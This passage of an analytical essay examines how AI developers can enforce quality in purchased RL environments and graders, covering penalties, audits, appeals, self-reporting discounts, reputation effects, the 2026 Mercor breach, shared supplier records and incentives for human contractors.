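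Triple damages alone would still be weak if the government collected only for tasks that inspectors caught. The expected cost of a shortcut on a $1,000 task would be $42. Adding the maximum civil penalty for each bad task caught would raise it to about $442, just enough to deter. But the penalty applies per claim, and a supplier that sent one invoice for the whole batch would normally have made only one claim. The law is much stronger when the government can prove its loss from a random sample, as some federal courts have allowed. The 40 inspections would then lead to an expected payment of $2,100 per shortcut (70% of three times the price).

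An AI developer spending its own money can't use this law. It can sue a dishonest supplier for fraud and, in many states, ask for punitive damages, but it must prove deliberate deception. The US Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the harm would be constitutional.

### What wrongful findings cost

Wrongful findings on 5% of sound tasks would cost a perfect supplier an average of $61,500 per batch, as calculated earlier, at $30,800 per finding. It will want about $31 more per task to cover this. The buyer gets most of that back in penalties, so the higher price alone is not a large loss. But the supplier's actual bill varies. About once in 20 batches, it would have at least five wrongful findings and owe $154,000 or more, nearly a quarter of its gross margin. If the penalty were $243,000 per finding, even the average bill would be $486,000.

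A large firm might accept that risk for a higher price, while a cautious one would sell to somebody else. Firms with few assets have the least reason to leave. Under the $6.2 million fixed penalty that this error rate would require, a perfect supplier with ample assets would lose about $5.4 million per batch on average. A start-up with $500,000 could lose only that much, so it could offer a much lower price. A penalty intended to raise standards would therefore drive away the suppliers most able to compensate the buyer.

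Appeals reduce this cost cheaply. Suppose a second expert reviews every finding using the first inspector's evidence, and upholds 95% of correct findings but only 10% of wrongful ones. The penalty needed falls slightly, from $30,800 to $30,300, because upheld findings distinguish guilty suppliers from innocent ones more reliably. A perfect supplier now averages one wrongful finding every five batches instead of two per batch, and its average loss per batch falls from $61,500 to about $6,100. At $1,000 each, the reviews cost about $2,000 per honest batch.

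These reviews should be automatic. If suppliers have to request them, guilty suppliers will request them too, since a 5% chance of escaping a $30,300 penalty is worth about $1,500. If they only had to refund $1,000, the same chance would be worth $50. Large penalties therefore lead to more disputes and give suppliers reason to spend more on lawyers.

Graduated penalties also protect honest suppliers, because they stay small when there are only a few findings, which may be mistakes. Suppose the supplier refunds the price of each of the first four failed tasks and pays $80,000 for each one after that. With the same 5% error rate and no appeals, a perfect supplier would pay an average of about $5,300 per batch in penalties. A supplier that took shortcuts throughout would have about 28 findings, too many to all be mistakes, and would owe $1.9 million for the 24 beyond the first four.

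This leniency allows some small-scale cheating. The supplier could gain most by taking shortcuts on about 95 tasks, which would leave it only about $13,000 better off. A buyer might reasonably accept that in return for lower prices and more bidders. The pilot batch can help set the number of findings that carry no penalty.

### Penalties that encourage hiding

A supplier can lower the 70% catch rate by disguising its shortcuts, for example with copied logs or tests that look thorough but check almost nothing. A larger penalty gives the supplier more reason to do this.

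Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor analyse this problem in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (2016), with factories that might harm workers or pollute rivers in mind. In their model, a supplier can improve its chance of passing an audit by spending money on preventing harm or on hiding problems from the auditor. Each kind of spending makes the other less useful. If hiding nearly always works, a supplier gains little from fixing a problem that the auditor would have missed, and the more problems it fixes, the less it has to hide.

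Newswise, describing an earlier version of the research, mentions hidden wastewater pipes and software that produces two sets of reports.

The table applies this idea to the invented contract. Proper work costs the supplier $400 more per task than a full shortcut. Suppose, for illustration, that partial checks cost $150 and leave 30% of tasks defective, and that disguising a task costs $250 and cuts the catch rate from 70% to 10%. Each of the last three columns shows the supplier's spending plus its expected penalty, so the supplier chooses the option with the lowest total.

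| Supplier's choice | Defective tasks | Cost per task, $28,600 penalty | Cost per task, $60,000 penalty | Cost per task, $80,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shortcut | 100% | $400 | $840 | $1,120 |
| Partial checks | 30% | $270 | $402 | $486 |
| Full shortcut, disguised | 100% | $307 | $370 | $410 |
| Partial checks, disguised | 30% | $417 | $436 | $448 |
| Proper work | 0% | $400 | $400 | $400 |

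With a penalty of $28,600, the supplier makes partial checks. If the buyer raises the penalty to $60,000, the supplier stops checking and disguises everything, so the share of defective tasks rises from 30% to 100%. But the inspectors report about four defects in their sample instead of eight, so a buyer that judged the change by its audit results would think it had worked. Proper work becomes the supplier's cheapest choice only at about $75,000. Doubling the audit rate at the original penalty backfires in the same way, because it doubles the expected penalty.

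Plambeck and Taylor find that more auditing and publicising bad reports can each lead a supplier to hide more and take less care. Penalising the harm itself, or the attempt to deceive an auditor, can have the same effect. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the cost of hiding rises as the supplier hides more, but it is enough that the supplier is likely to succeed in hiding. Plambeck and Taylor think this is common in practice, though their evidence for that is anecdotal.

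In the same model, paying a supplier less can also make it take more care when this condition holds. A supplier with a smaller margin loses less by failing an audit, so it spends less on hiding problems, which makes preventing them more worthwhile. This seems to contradict the earlier warning that suppliers cut corners when buyers refuse to raise prices, but the result depends on suppliers hiding problems. A buyer should therefore be fairly sure that its suppliers are deceiving its auditors before it cuts their pay to improve quality.

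Better detection is a safer response than a larger penalty. In the table's example, if inspectors caught 30% of disguised shortcuts instead of 10%, disguise would cost the supplier $421 per task at the $28,600 penalty and $610 at the $60,000 penalty. The supplier would then make partial checks at the lower penalty and do proper work at the higher one. To improve detection, the buyer could vary the tests it runs and show inspectors the disguised shortcuts that later turn up in training. If it can't improve detection, it should not treat a drop in findings after penalties rise as proof of better work.

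Plambeck and Taylor say similar results apply to unauthorised subcontracting. Tougher inspection of payment records might lead a supplier to pay its subcontractor through another company.

### Lower penalties for suppliers that confess

Suppose a supplier's chief executive discovers, just after delivery, that some contractors skipped the required attacks on 100 graders. If telling the buyer costs $28,600 per task, the company would owe $2.86 million, but it can expect to pay only $40,000 if it stays silent. The contract needs to make telling the buyer cost less than staying silent, without making it profitable to skip the attacks.

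*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how an enforcer can do this by charging people who report themselves a fixed sum, roughly equal to the average penalty they could expect if they didn't report. Offenders still expect to pay about as much as before, so deterrence doesn't weaken. The enforcer saves the expense of catching those who report, and people who dislike risk are better off with a certain penalty than an uncertain one. An AI developer can also remove a bad task before spending up to $2,400 on training with it, which may be worth more than the other two benefits.

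A clause in the invented contract could raise the penalty for an undeclared shortcut to $36,000, so the supplier could expect to pay $504 for each one it hides. A supplier that declares a shortcut would do the missing work at its own expense, which costs $400, and pay a $50 fee. The total of $450 is less than the expected penalty for hiding the shortcut but more than the shortcut saved, so taking a shortcut and then declaring it is never better than doing the work properly.

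The deadline for declaring shortcuts must come after the supplier hands over its final files but before the public draw. Once a task is drawn, the expected penalty for a shortcut in it is 70% of $36,000, or $25,200. If declaring a shortcut still cost $450 at that point, the supplier would declare the shortcuts in the 40 drawn tasks and no others. The buyer should add the repaired tasks to the pool before the draw, so that inspectors may open them too.

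Honest mistakes need different terms. If an ordinary defect leads only to a refund, staying silent about it costs the supplier $14 on average, so the supplier has no financial reason to report a defect that costs more than that to repair. The contract can require the supplier to disclose every defect its own checks reveal, and apply the $36,000 penalty when logs on the buyer's server show that it knew of a defect and didn't disclose it. The buyer could pay part of the bill for expensive repairs, since it avoids the computing cost. It should reimburse only documented work, because a reward for each reported defect would encourage suppliers to create defects.

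Suppliers may also discover faults after the draw. The contract could then let a supplier that confesses keep the rest of its holdback if it repairs the fault and pays a fee that rises with each training run. Similarly, under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce triple damages to double if the offender tells the government everything it knows about the violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation.

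A discount will not persuade a supplier to confess if it is confident that it can hide its shortcuts. With the disguise in the table, the expected penalty for silence is $72, far below the $450 cost of confessing. Better inspections therefore also make this clause more effective. Suppliers will also stay silent if they expect to lose the next order by confessing, so the buyer has to show that it treats suppliers who report their own faults better than those it catches.

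## Reputation and the loss of future contracts

A buyer can punish a supplier without a court or a holdback by no longer ordering from it. The supplier then loses the profit it would have made on future orders. This works even against a start-up with no assets to seize, as long as the start-up expects to keep earning money from that buyer.

### Why honest work must pay more than it costs

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when the threat of losing future sales is enough by itself to keep a firm honest. In the model, courts enforce no promises, managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and buyers can't tell good work from the bare minimum before they pay. If a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying.

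Even when news spreads that well, competition can make cheating profitable. If the price only just covers the cost of good work, a firm loses no profit when its customers leave. Buyers foresee this and offer only the price of minimum work, so nobody produces the better version, although buyers would gladly have paid for it. The solution is a price far enough above cost that the profit on future sales exceeds the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because people trusted them with precious metals.

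Carl Shapiro worked out how large the premium must be. The formula in Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper, is

price ≥ cost of good work + r × (cost of good work − cost of minimum work),

where r is the interest rate over one production period. Suppose the supplier in the invented contract delivers a batch every quarter, and that overheads bring its full cost to $850 per task. That leaves a margin of 15%, or $300,000 per batch. (The gross margin of $660,000 used earlier leaves out overheads.) Suppose also that the supplier values a dollar of next quarter's profit at 90 cents today, which makes r about 11%. The shortcut saves $400, so the price must be at least $850 + $44, or $894. The contract's $1,000 is enough.

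The published version, Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, describes the premium as compensation for investing in a reputation. A new firm has no record, so buyers pay it only the price of minimum work until it has proved itself. In this example, a newcomer would sell its first 2,000 tasks for $450 each, lose $800,000, and then recover the loss at $44 per task. If buyers paid newcomers the full price, a "fly-by-night" firm could deliver one bad batch, keep $550 per task and leave. A developer takes this risk when it gives an unknown start-up a large first order at $1,000 per task. Few start-ups could absorb an $800,000 loss, so a small first order with a large holdback is a more practical form of probation.

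Minimum standards reduce the premium needed to keep the supplier honest. If logs on the buyer's server forced the supplier to do half the work it would otherwise skip, the shortcut would save only $200 and the premium would fall to $22. But if the buyer took a year to notice bad work, the premium would have to rise to $210, and the $1,000 price would be too low. The price would also be too low if the buyer ordered 8,000 tasks once a year instead of 2,000 a quarter, because the supplier could then cheat on a whole year's work before losing anything.

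### What the next orders are worth

Suppose the buyer drops the supplier for good when it discovers cheating. The supplier gains the saving for certain and loses its future profit only if the buyer finds out, so it stays honest if

chance of a finding × value of future profit ≥ one-time gain.

Future profit is $300,000 a quarter, and each quarter counts for 90% as much as the one before, so future profits are worth $300,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = $2.7 million today. Taking shortcuts on a whole batch saves $800,000. The threat of losing future contracts therefore deters shortcuts if the chance of discovery is at least 30%, which it easily is for a familiar shortcut used on every task. But if the supplier found a shortcut with only a 20% chance of discovery, it would cheat, because its expected loss of $540,000 would be less than the $800,000 saved.

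Orders can also stop for reasons unrelated to the supplier's work. If there is a 50% chance of this each quarter, each future quarter's profit is worth only 45% as much as the previous quarter's, and the total value of future profit drops to about $245,000, which is too little to deter the supplier even if discovery were certain.

| Chance each quarter that orders stop for other reasons | Value of future profit | Chance of discovery needed | Lowest price that deters if discovery is certain |
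|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,700,000 | 30% | $894 |
| 5% | $1,769,000 | 45% | $918 |
| 10% | $1,279,000 | 63% | $944 |
| 20% | $771,000 | No chance is enough | $1,006 |
| 50% | $245,000 | No chance is enough | $1,339 |

A supplier that values next quarter's profit at 90% of this quarter's is very impatient, since this corresponds to an interest rate of about 52% a year. At the 15% annual rate used earlier for holdbacks, future orders that were certain to continue would be worth $8.4 million. If the orders had an even chance of ending each quarter, they would be worth only $280,000, and a patient supplier would have little more to lose than an impatient one.

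Klein and Leffler argue that the threat of losing repeat business may be the cheapest way to enforce a promise, because going to court is expensive. Whether it is the cheapest depends on how secure that business is. Raising the price to $1,339 would cost the buyer $678,000 more per batch, while a $1 million holdback would cost the two firms about $50,000 in financing.

The supplier's loss also depends on which costs it can cut. Klein and Leffler compare the price with the costs a firm could recover by using its resources elsewhere. If the supplier has signed a long lease and built software that suits only this buyer, it must keep paying for them after the orders stop, so its loss is closer to $660,000 a quarter than $300,000. Building to one developer's technical framework, as Anthropic reportedly asks most of its suppliers to do, is partly an investment of this kind. It makes the supplier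 more trustworthy but also more vulnerable to a buyer that falsely claims defects.

An unusually large order can tempt a normally honest supplier to cheat. On an order of 8,000 tasks, cheating would save it $3.2 million, more than the $2.7 million its future business is worth. The buyer should hold back more of the payment on such an order, and on the last batch before a contract ends.

Dropping suppliers too readily weakens the threat of losing future contracts, because a firm that expects to lose the account soon anyway has little reason to protect it. An honest firm with defects in 1% of its tasks has a 24.5% chance of at least one finding in each batch. If a single finding ended the relationship, the firm's future profit would be worth about $636,000, less than the $800,000 it could save by cheating straight away. If the buyer instead dropped the firm only after two findings in the same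 batch, that profit would be worth about $2 million.

### How well the threat works in this market

Environment suppliers have few customers, so losing one is costly. A start-up with three equal accounts would lose a third of its sales. In Klein and Leffler's model, it would lose the other two accounts as well. With contracts like the invented one, it would then be risking $8.1 million to save $800,000, so a 10% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it.

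But AI developers have good reasons not to warn each other. A warning may reveal what kind of data they are buying, and it saves a competitor from wasting money. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, considers markets where buyers can judge quality only imperfectly even after using the product. Good firms in these markets end up with more customers, partly because fewer leave dissatisfied and partly because word of mouth brings in new ones. When developers keep their experiences secret, good suppliers lose most of the benefit of word of mouth.

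Word of mouth matters most when several developers buy the same environment. Huxiu quotes a Mercor vice-president who says that some datasets go only to the lab that helped design them, while others can go to several customers. Suppose a supplier sells one batch to four labs for $500,000 each, and each lab has an independent 20% chance of discovering the shortcut. If labs keep their discoveries to themselves, the supplier's expected loss is still $540,000. If the first lab to discover it tells the others and all four leave, the expected loss rises to about $1.6 million. Shared products would then be safer to buy than exclusive ones, unless each lab relied on the others to check them.

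Future orders also depend on developers continuing to buy from outside. Some are moving work in-house, and a supplier that expects its customers to do the same has less reason to protect its reputation. Demand could still grow fast enough to outweigh this. Huxiu reports Mercor's estimate that the leading labs have so far obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, though Mercor is not a neutral source. According to 茄子, Mercor expects developers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91%. Mercor also forecasts that its gross margin will rise from 33% to 46% next year, which would make each lost order more costly.

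Even a satisfied customer rarely orders the same thing twice. Huxiu explains that once a supplier has covered one branch of law, the next order has to cover another. A good record in contract law is some evidence of how well the supplier manages its experts, but weaker evidence that its tax-law graders work.

A developer can make a supplier's future orders more secure by promising regular work for two years as long as audits go well. Even if cheating were certain to be discovered, the promise would deter a supplier from cheating on a whole batch only if it brought the chance of orders stopping for other reasons below about 19% a quarter. The promise costs little if the developer would have bought the tasks anyway, but its research plans may change within months.

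Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheating firm can't come back under a new name. A start-up can close and reopen quite easily, and its founders can sell the company before anyone discovers its shortcuts. The sale turns expected future profit into cash, and the new owner bears the loss if customers later leave. A well-informed acquirer would pay less for a firm with bad graders. Mercor was in a good position to judge Deeptune because it had been a customer and Mercor's chief executive had invested in Deeptune, as Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Other acquirers may know much less. A buyer of tasks can ask who founded a new supplier and what happened to their previous companies, and it can write the contract so that clawbacks still apply after a sale.

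### The Mercor breach

In spring 2026, one of the largest suppliers had a very public security failure that began with an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP had obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details through an earlier attack on a security scanner. On 27 March, the group published two versions of the library with code that collected passwords and access keys. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but many companies install such updates automatically.

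Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A spokesperson said that the company had acted promptly to contain the damage and that outside investigators were at work (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion group called Lapsus$ then said it had about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, a user database and recordings of interviews. It published samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages.

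The four-terabyte figure comes from the hackers, and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) pointed out in April that Mercor had confirmed neither that figure nor the full extent of the exposure. A class action filed on 1 April alleged that poor security had put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft. Customers also worried that the stolen files might have revealed how each of them selected and graded its training data, because Mercor worked for several competing developers at once.

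Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data but kept its projects running. Anthropic made no public comment, and The Next Web understood that Google was assessing the damage. In late July, 茄子 reported that Meta had still not resumed work.

Mercor nevertheless earned more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In November investors valued it at $20 billion, double its valuation in October 2025. Riley notes that part of the $750 million it raised went to employees selling shares, and that the company has not said how much.

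Meta's pause shows that a large customer will suspend work with an important supplier within days. The cost to Mercor is harder to estimate because nobody outside the companies knows how much Meta was spending or how fast Mercor would otherwise have grown. Mercor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled between September 2025 and June 2026, while its valuation only doubled. Investors may have valued the company lower because of the breach, but they also tend to pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger.

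The other customers' behaviour is weak evidence about how they would treat bad tasks. The breach was a security failure that began in somebody else's software and hit thousands of companies, so customers could reasonably blame it partly on bad luck. They would have learned much more about what to expect from the next order if they had seen evidence that Mercor had deliberately left graders untested. But they might never have heard about that. The breach became public through the hackers, the press and a lawsuit, while a developer that finds a batch of leaking graders can complain privately.

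Mercor was also unusually hard to replace, with millions of experts signed up and several large customers. The data-labelling firm Sama was winding down within months of losing its Meta contract, although it blamed lawsuits. A buyer's threat to leave is likely to have the most influence on small suppliers and the least on those the buyer can't easily replace.

### Sharing records between buyers

Each developer can keep its own list of approved suppliers and a scorecard of their audit results, but one buyer's record grows slowly. If inspectors recognise 70% of defects and find none in 40 tasks, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If four developers each inspected three batches of 40 tasks and found no defects, their combined 480 inspections would lower that limit to about 0.9%. Pooling their results costs very little compared with the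 $440,000 a single buyer would spend on the 440 extra inspections.

The US government runs a shared system with much harsher consequences. An agency can debar a contractor, usually for up to three years, for offences such as fraud or wilful failure to carry out a contract. The government publishes the names of debarred firms on SAM.gov, and other federal agencies generally can't give them new contracts. An agency can extend the debarment to affiliated companies and to individuals who took part in the misconduct, which makes it harder to start again under a new name. The contractor gets notice and a chance to reply, and it may avoid debarment by showing that it has fixed the problem. Officials rate ordinary performance in a separate, non-public database, where contractors can respond to criticism.

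AI developers have no equivalent of the government's exclusion list, and a private one would lack the government's procedures for evidence and appeal. Public incident databases are not a substitute. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, an incident monitor entry, says Meta halted work with Mercor. Software wrote the summary from news articles, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The monitor will not include a faulty grader that no journalist hears about.

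Public hubs of RL environments, such as Prime Intellect's, offer better evidence because anyone can download a task, run the grader and repeat others' tests. A supplier could publish a few environments there to show what it can do. It would choose its best work, though, so these are no substitute for a random sample of what it sells. Suppliers also can't publish exclusive tasks, and public tasks lose value once models have trained on the answers.

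Developers that pool records must be careful about competition law. In 1925, the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information about builders who used a price guaranteed for one job to obtain cement for others. In 1941, it ruled against dress manufacturers that had jointly refused to supply shops selling copies of their designs, even though they considered the copying wrong. Sharing facts to prevent fraud is therefore much safer than agreeing on whom to boycott. The risk is greater for AI developers because a handful of them buy most of what suppliers like Mercor sell, so a joint refusal to buy could put a supplier out of business.

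An independent body could collect the results, leave out prices and buying plans, and let each developer decide for itself what to do. It would also have to describe tasks in general terms, since competitors would learn from "400 failed tasks in protein design" what a developer was training.

Mistakes in a shared record can be expensive even if few people see them. In 1976, the credit-reporting agency Dun & Bradstreet wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A jury awarded the contractor $350,000, and the Supreme Court let the award stand in 1985. Truth is generally a defence to defamation. Many American states also protect reports made in good faith between parties with a common interest, but that protection can fail if the reporter was reckless.

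The record should therefore state that inspectors opened 40 tasks and that two failed a named test, without claiming that the supplier cheated. An independent expert should confirm the findings first. Only firms that have bought and tested the tasks should be able to submit results, because competitors stand to gain from each other's failures. For example, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor's sales to Chinese customers, according to Куликова. Suppliers should be able to add a reply, and entries should expire after a few years. The record should also distinguish faults that a supplier reported itself from those that inspectors found, or suppliers will have another reason to hide them.

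## The contractors behind the supplier

Suppliers usually hire contractors to write the tasks, solve them and attack the graders. A large project may involve thousands of contractors. The buyer's penalties, such as canceling an order over bad tasks, fall on the supplier, so they improve the work only if the supplier gives its contractors a reason to do it properly.

Suppose 200 contractors write the 2,000 tasks in the invented contract, ten each, for $500 a task. A contractor paid per task who takes a shortcut keeps the time saved, worth $400. The supplier saves nothing and pays a $28,600 penalty if an inspector catches the task, so each shortcut costs it $400 on average. The supplier therefore has good reason to prevent shortcuts, but contractors have no reason to avoid them unless the supplier gives them one.

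The buyer's own audit is unlikely to catch an individual contractor. Someone who takes shortcuts on all ten tasks has an 87% chance that inspectors won't detect any of the shortcuts.

The supplier can do much better by inspecting one randomly chosen task from each contractor. A contractor with ten bad tasks then has a 70% chance of being caught. If getting caught means losing the whole $5,000 fee, the expected loss is $3,500, slightly less than the $4,000 of time saved. If the contractor also hopes to earn $10,000 on later projects, the expected loss rises to $10,500 and shortcuts no longer pay. The 200 inspections would cost the supplier $200,000, about 30% of its gross margin. A researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain that motivating contractors and checking their work was "the grunt work" of the business, and that people who could oversee it were hard to find.

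### A ban on AI, and how reviewers enforce it

The most detailed public account of how companies police these contractors concerns related work, much of it rating ChatGPT's answers. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors, whom 404 Media kept anonymous because they were not allowed to speak to the press.

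The documents are the firmer evidence. According to one, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Under another, contractors who review other contractors' work may not use AI, even for grammar or translation. They also may not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable. Reviewers should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue. If they suspect AI, they must not tell the person why, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. The signs Cox lists include repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast work.

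The remaining evidence is testimony from contractors. One said that colleagues used AI, and lost their jobs for it, "all the time". Another admitted using it and showed 404 Media what they said was a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Nobody gave a count, so it is unclear how common AI use is or how many people get away with it.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A spokesperson said that Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that the company invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The statement does not specify what counts as confirmation. OpenAI declined to comment, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

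A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. They doubted this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. This is one anonymous person's account of their own conduct, but the two habits call for different responses. Picking at random saves effort, and better checks or better pay might stop it. Choosing the worst answer takes at least some attention, and the contractor did it to harm the model.

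A ban on AI makes more sense for ratings than for RL tasks. A rating is supposed to record what a person thinks, so a model's rating doesn't meet the buyer's need even if it is sensible. For a task, the buyer mainly cares whether the instruction is clear and the grader works. One founder told Barber and Denain that "expert level prompting" mattered more than machine learning skills for creating tasks, and a researcher thought that heavy users of AI coding tools might be the best judges of what models find hard. A blanket ban would stop these people from using the tools they are good at. The contract could instead name the steps that a person must do unaided, such as the blind solve, and allow AI elsewhere if the supplier discloses it.

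### Planted questions

Suppliers can test contractors with planted questions, often called golden questions, whose answers the supplier already knows. For contractors who check graders, these would be tasks containing faults the supplier added on purpose.

Planting more faults makes it much easier to tell careful checkers from half-hearted ones. Suppose a careful checker spots 70% of planted faults, and a half-hearted one, who properly checks only half the tasks, spots 35%. With ten planted faults and a pass mark of four, the careful checker fails about 1% of the time, but the half-hearted one passes 49% of the time. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 21, the careful checker fails less than 1% of the time, and the half-hearted one passes about 2% of the time.

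That calculation assumes people don't adjust to the test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator, or data labeler, who does. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator's care, as estimated from the planted questions, reaches a set threshold. The annotator knows the rule, dislikes risk, and chooses how much effort to put in.

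In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of misjudging someone well above the mark falls exponentially as the number of questions, n, grows. But in this model, the annotator makes less effort as the test becomes more accurate, because a smaller safety margin is then enough to earn the bonus. Since the annotator stays close to the mark, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The paper proves that no bonus of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. By that formula, going from 25 planted questions to 100 removes a little under 60% of the variance.

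According to the model, planted questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues tested the second point with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Some planted questions were realistic comparisons between two answers, chosen because a model trained on human preferences predicted with high confidence which one people would prefer. Others told the annotator which option to select. For each kind, the researchers compared the accuracy on ordinary questions of people who got every planted question right with that of people who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the realistic questions, so they were better at identifying careful people, but the comparison does not establish that they made anybody more careful.

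Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of planted questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators can exploit a system with very few. A supplier would also have to keep replacing the questions, because contractors could compare them on Slack. The contractors in Cox's article already post suspicious examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether the examples are AI.

Tests that workers know about can help too. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* examines them for jobs such as marking the objects in a picture, where people can choose how much effort to make. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality up better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses tied to the results improved it further.

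### Repeated questions and blind solvers

A company can't use planted questions to check work that has no known answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers people who choose the better of two answers, which is often a matter of taste. On three of four datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 choices per annotator to reliably tell someone who always took care from someone who sometimes guessed. If each annotator made 1,000 choices a week, the company might as well pay the experts to do the work, though it would still need a way to check them.

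The paper proposes asking the same question twice. Someone who always takes care and has stable preferences gives the same answer both times, while someone who guesses on a fifth of the questions does so only 90% of the time. A supplier could use this to check contractors who judge whether an instruction is clear, but it would not work on those who write tasks. A contractor who pastes both copies into the same AI model may also look consistent.

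Blind solves have a similar weakness. If the solver and the task's writer ask the same model, they may get the same wrong answer.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed a score for multiple-choice work that discounts this kind of agreement. The company has a model answer the questions, then groups them by the model's answer. Within each group, it measures how often two workers agree on the same question, then subtracts how often one worker's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. The difference measures agreement that the model's answers can't explain, so workers who copy the model or guess should score close to zero.

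The researchers replaced some of the workers in four real sets of labels with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or usually gave the most common answer. On average, the score ranked a random real worker above a random cheat 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the data. Some real workers still scored below the average cheat.

The method works only if people notice things that the model misses, and it works best if the company uses the same model as the cheats. All five models in the study are now old, and Zhang and colleagues expected the gap between models and people to narrow. The score also doesn't work on code fixes. For blind solves, a dated log of someone working through the problem is probably better evidence than agreement between two answers.

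### Paying for good work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested bonuses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted typos. Some could earn an extra dollar by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. This group found 1.3 more typos on average than people offered no bonus.

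People who received the extra dollar unconditionally improved by the same amount, though this cost more because everyone got the money. They may have worried about losing it, since a customer on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, which leaves the worker with no pay and a lower approval rating. People without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos when told that finding one was enough to get paid. A supplier that sometimes refuses bad tasks may already get much of the effect of a bonus, and promising to pay for everything could make the work worse.

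Across four kinds of task, bonuses helped only where people who spent longer did better work. A supplier can check whether that is true of its own tasks by comparing the hours each contractor spent on a pilot batch with the defects inspectors found. Contractors who spend longer attacking a grader will probably find more flaws in it. If spending longer on instructions doesn't make them clearer, training or different writers would help more than a bonus.

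The shape of the bonus matters too. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a single bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with measured quality, based on how far each falls short of the result the company could get if it saw the annotator's effort directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the single bonus and 1/n for the steady scale. The 1/n rate is the fastest any contract can achieve in the model. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the shortfall to about 42% of its original size with the single bonus and to 25% with the steady scale. The result depends on annotators being able to vary their effort by small amounts. Earlier research found that a single bonus does better when they can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort.

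A supplier also has to find out how large its bonuses should be. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014), in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, model a customer that posts one task after another, each with a scale of payments for different levels of quality. A new worker arrives each time and decides whether to accept and how hard to work. The customer sees the quality but not the effort, and knows nothing in advance about the workers. (Where quality is hard to check, the paper suggests putting questions with known answers into each batch of work.)

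Their algorithm starts with the whole range of possible payment scales, tests examples, and divides the promising parts of the range more finely as results come in. The main theorem limits the customer's loss relative to using the best scale on its list from the start. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the total loss over T tasks grows no faster than T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d measures how hard it is to narrow down the range. If d is 1, the average loss per task falls to roughly a tenth when the number of tasks rises a thousandfold. That is slow for a batch of 2,000, so a supplier would do better to compare two or three bonus levels than to search the whole range. The model also treats every worker as new, so it leaves out the threat of losing future work, which was the main deterrent in the example of the 200 contractors.

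### What a supplier can take from a contractor

Passing the $28,600 penalty on to a contractor who earned $5,000 would achieve little, since few contractors could pay it. A contractor who plans to leave at the end of the project can lose only their fee, and the law may protect part of it.

US federal law bars employers from deducting the cost of an employee's mistakes if this takes pay below the minimum wage. California generally forbids such deductions unless the employee was dishonest or grossly negligent. British law requires a contract term or written consent. Independent contractors have much less protection, but workers have sued both Scale AI and Surge, arguing that they should count as employees. The algorithm in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* can include a minimum payment for every completed task, though this reduces the amount a contractor can lose for bad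 work. If $200 of each $500 fee were guaranteed, the contractor with ten bad tasks and no plans to return would face an expected loss of only $2,100. Bonuses and the prospect of more work are therefore safer incentives than deductions.

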